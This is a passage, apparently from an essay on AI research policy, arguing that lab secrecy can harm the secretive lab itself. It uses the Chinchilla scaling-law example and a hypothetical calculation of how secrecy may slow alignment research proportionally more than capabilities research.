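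Secrecy can also harm the lab that practises it. In a 1989 essay, discussed in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz argued that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even for a country competing with an adversary. In AI, openness can help other labs correct their mistakes. If DeepMind had kept its Chinchilla result secret, OpenAI might have gone on wasting compute until it found the mistake in its own scaling law.

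These two cases can both be right, because one is about the amount of work lost and the other is about the share. For example, secrecy might waste 1,000 of 10,000 years of work by capabilities researchers and 100 of 400 years by alignment researchers. Capabilities research would then lose ten times as much work but slow by only 10%, while alignment research would slow by 25%. The asymmetry claim is about speed, so it depends on the percentages, which nobody has measured.
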